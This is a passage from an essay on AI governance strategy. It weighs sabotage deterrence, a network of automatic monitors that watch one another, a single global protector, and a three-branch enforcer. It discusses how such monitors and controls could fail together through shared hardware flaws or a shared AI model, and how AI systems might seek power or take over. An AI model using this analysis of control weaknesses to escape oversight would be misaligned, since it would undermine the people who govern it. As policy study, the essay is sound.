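*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that MAIM would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep making advanced AI easier to build. It adds that states might respond by building AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, which could make those systems more likely to seek power.

Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that some threat of sabotage will exist anyway, but the critics who doubt that it can prevent a determined state from building superintelligence have the stronger case. MIRI recommends an earlier limit, on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could then see a breach sooner and would have more time to respond, but everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

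### Watchers who watch one another

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann propose a network of automatic monitors meant to prevent attacks with engineered germs or tiny machines without giving anyone the power of Bostrom's surveillance state. The monitors would watch for weapons and for faults in one another, and would show information to people only if it met criteria that everyone had agreed beforehand. If one monitor malfunctioned, the others would disable it.

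William Binney, a former official at the US National Security Agency, had tried something similar with a system called ThinThread. It kept information about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. An agency that has sole control of safeguards can also remove them, which is a good reason to give several independent groups control over the monitors.

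Peterson and colleagues' plan requires all the major powers to switch on the network at the same time. But the first country to learn how to build it might attack before its rivals caught up, and fear of this would give each country a reason to strike first. They call this a Hobbesian trap and admit they see no simple way out.

The monitors could also share a flaw. The paper's best example of secure software is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security and survived a serious attempt to break into it. The proof assumes that the hardware works as specified. If every monitor ran seL4 on the same kind of chip, a fault in the chip could disable them all. Different chips and programs would be less likely to fail together, but engineers would have to prove each one secure.

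For AI, Peterson and colleagues recommend many systems with different owners and goals that check and balance one another. They argue that if people can control what the first very capable AI does, they should use that control to stop it from taking over rather than try to design a perfect ruler. This avoids having to decide what all of humanity wants. Their claim that civilisation has already survived superintelligences, namely companies and governments, is less convincing because those organisations consist of people who sleep, disagree and sometimes refuse orders.

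### The case for a single protector

Defenders of a singleton can reply that it would have nobody to race against, whereas several powers may race, fight or leave gaps in protection. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Andreas Kluth compares the race between the United States and China to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both die.

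Gaps in protection may be an even stronger argument against dividing power. If anyone could make a germ able to kill billions, each of the world's roughly 200 states would have to stop its own attackers. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one failed would be 87%. Dividing the world into more jurisdictions increases the danger unless neighbours can step in when one fails. A single protector with a 1% annual chance of failure would protect much better against this danger.

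But creating a singleton may require the same race. According to Amadori and colleagues, some supporters of American dominance hope that the United States and its allies will gain a large enough lead that China accepts limits on its own AI in return for a share of the benefits. China could instead attack before the lead became decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an attempted monopoly would invite this kind of sabotage. States could avoid the problem by agreeing to create a singleton, but they might not need one if they trusted one another enough to agree.

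A smaller version of this dispute concerns whether Western countries should combine their AI companies into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought considered this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between those companies, but it might intensify the race with China. It would also remove rivals that could notice and resist an abuse of power by the leading company. They tentatively concluded that a single project would do more harm than good.

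RAND researchers have since looked for plans that do not depend on how many projects there are. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter AI-enabled attacks, whether AI develops quickly or slowly. Similarly, a poisoned reservoir does less harm to a town that has its own wells, no matter who was guarding the reservoir. Such preparations don't require anyone to win a race, but they would be little use against an enemy that could defeat every defence.

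### An enforcer with a short list of tasks

One compromise is to create a single enforcer for the few dangers that governments cannot handle separately, and leave everything else to them. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work and inspected every country, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Americans would have given up their bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Limiting the authority's tasks did not settle this dispute, and the plan failed.

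Such an enforcer would also need internal divisions, because the power to search every laboratory for weapons could easily serve other purposes. Suppose it has three independent branches. Any branch can raise an alarm, but two must agree before anyone uses force. If each branch has a 1% chance a year of wrongly supporting an attack and a 1% chance of wrongly refusing to stop a real threat, the enforcer has about a 0.03% chance of making each mistake. Requiring all three to agree would make a wrongful attack much rarer but raise the chance of a wrongful refusal to about 3%.

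These figures again assume that the branches are independent. If the branches used the same AI model to judge threats, its errors would put a lower limit on both risks. Each branch would also need some way to stop the others. England's Parliament could restrain the Crown after 1688 partly because soldiers needed pay. Machines do not need pay, so another branch might have to control their electricity or software instead. Even then, machines with stored power and working software could keep fighting for some time.

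Such an enforcer would be a monopoly in roughly Weber's sense, because nobody outside the system could rightfully use the kinds of force it controlled. Peterson and colleagues accept this about their own network, which they say would maintain "an effective monopoly of force". But it would not be a monopoly in the sense the monopoly premise requires, a power without rivals, because each branch would have two rivals able to stop it. People whom one branch mistreated could appeal to the others.

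Hobbes would have expected the three branches to fight until one of them ruled. If that happened, if they all agreed to abuse their power, or if one person secretly controlled them all, people would again be living under a dominant controller. A divided enforcer is therefore an alternative to a dominant controller only while its branches remain able and willing to resist one another, and outsiders may not know whether they are until two of them have to stop the third.
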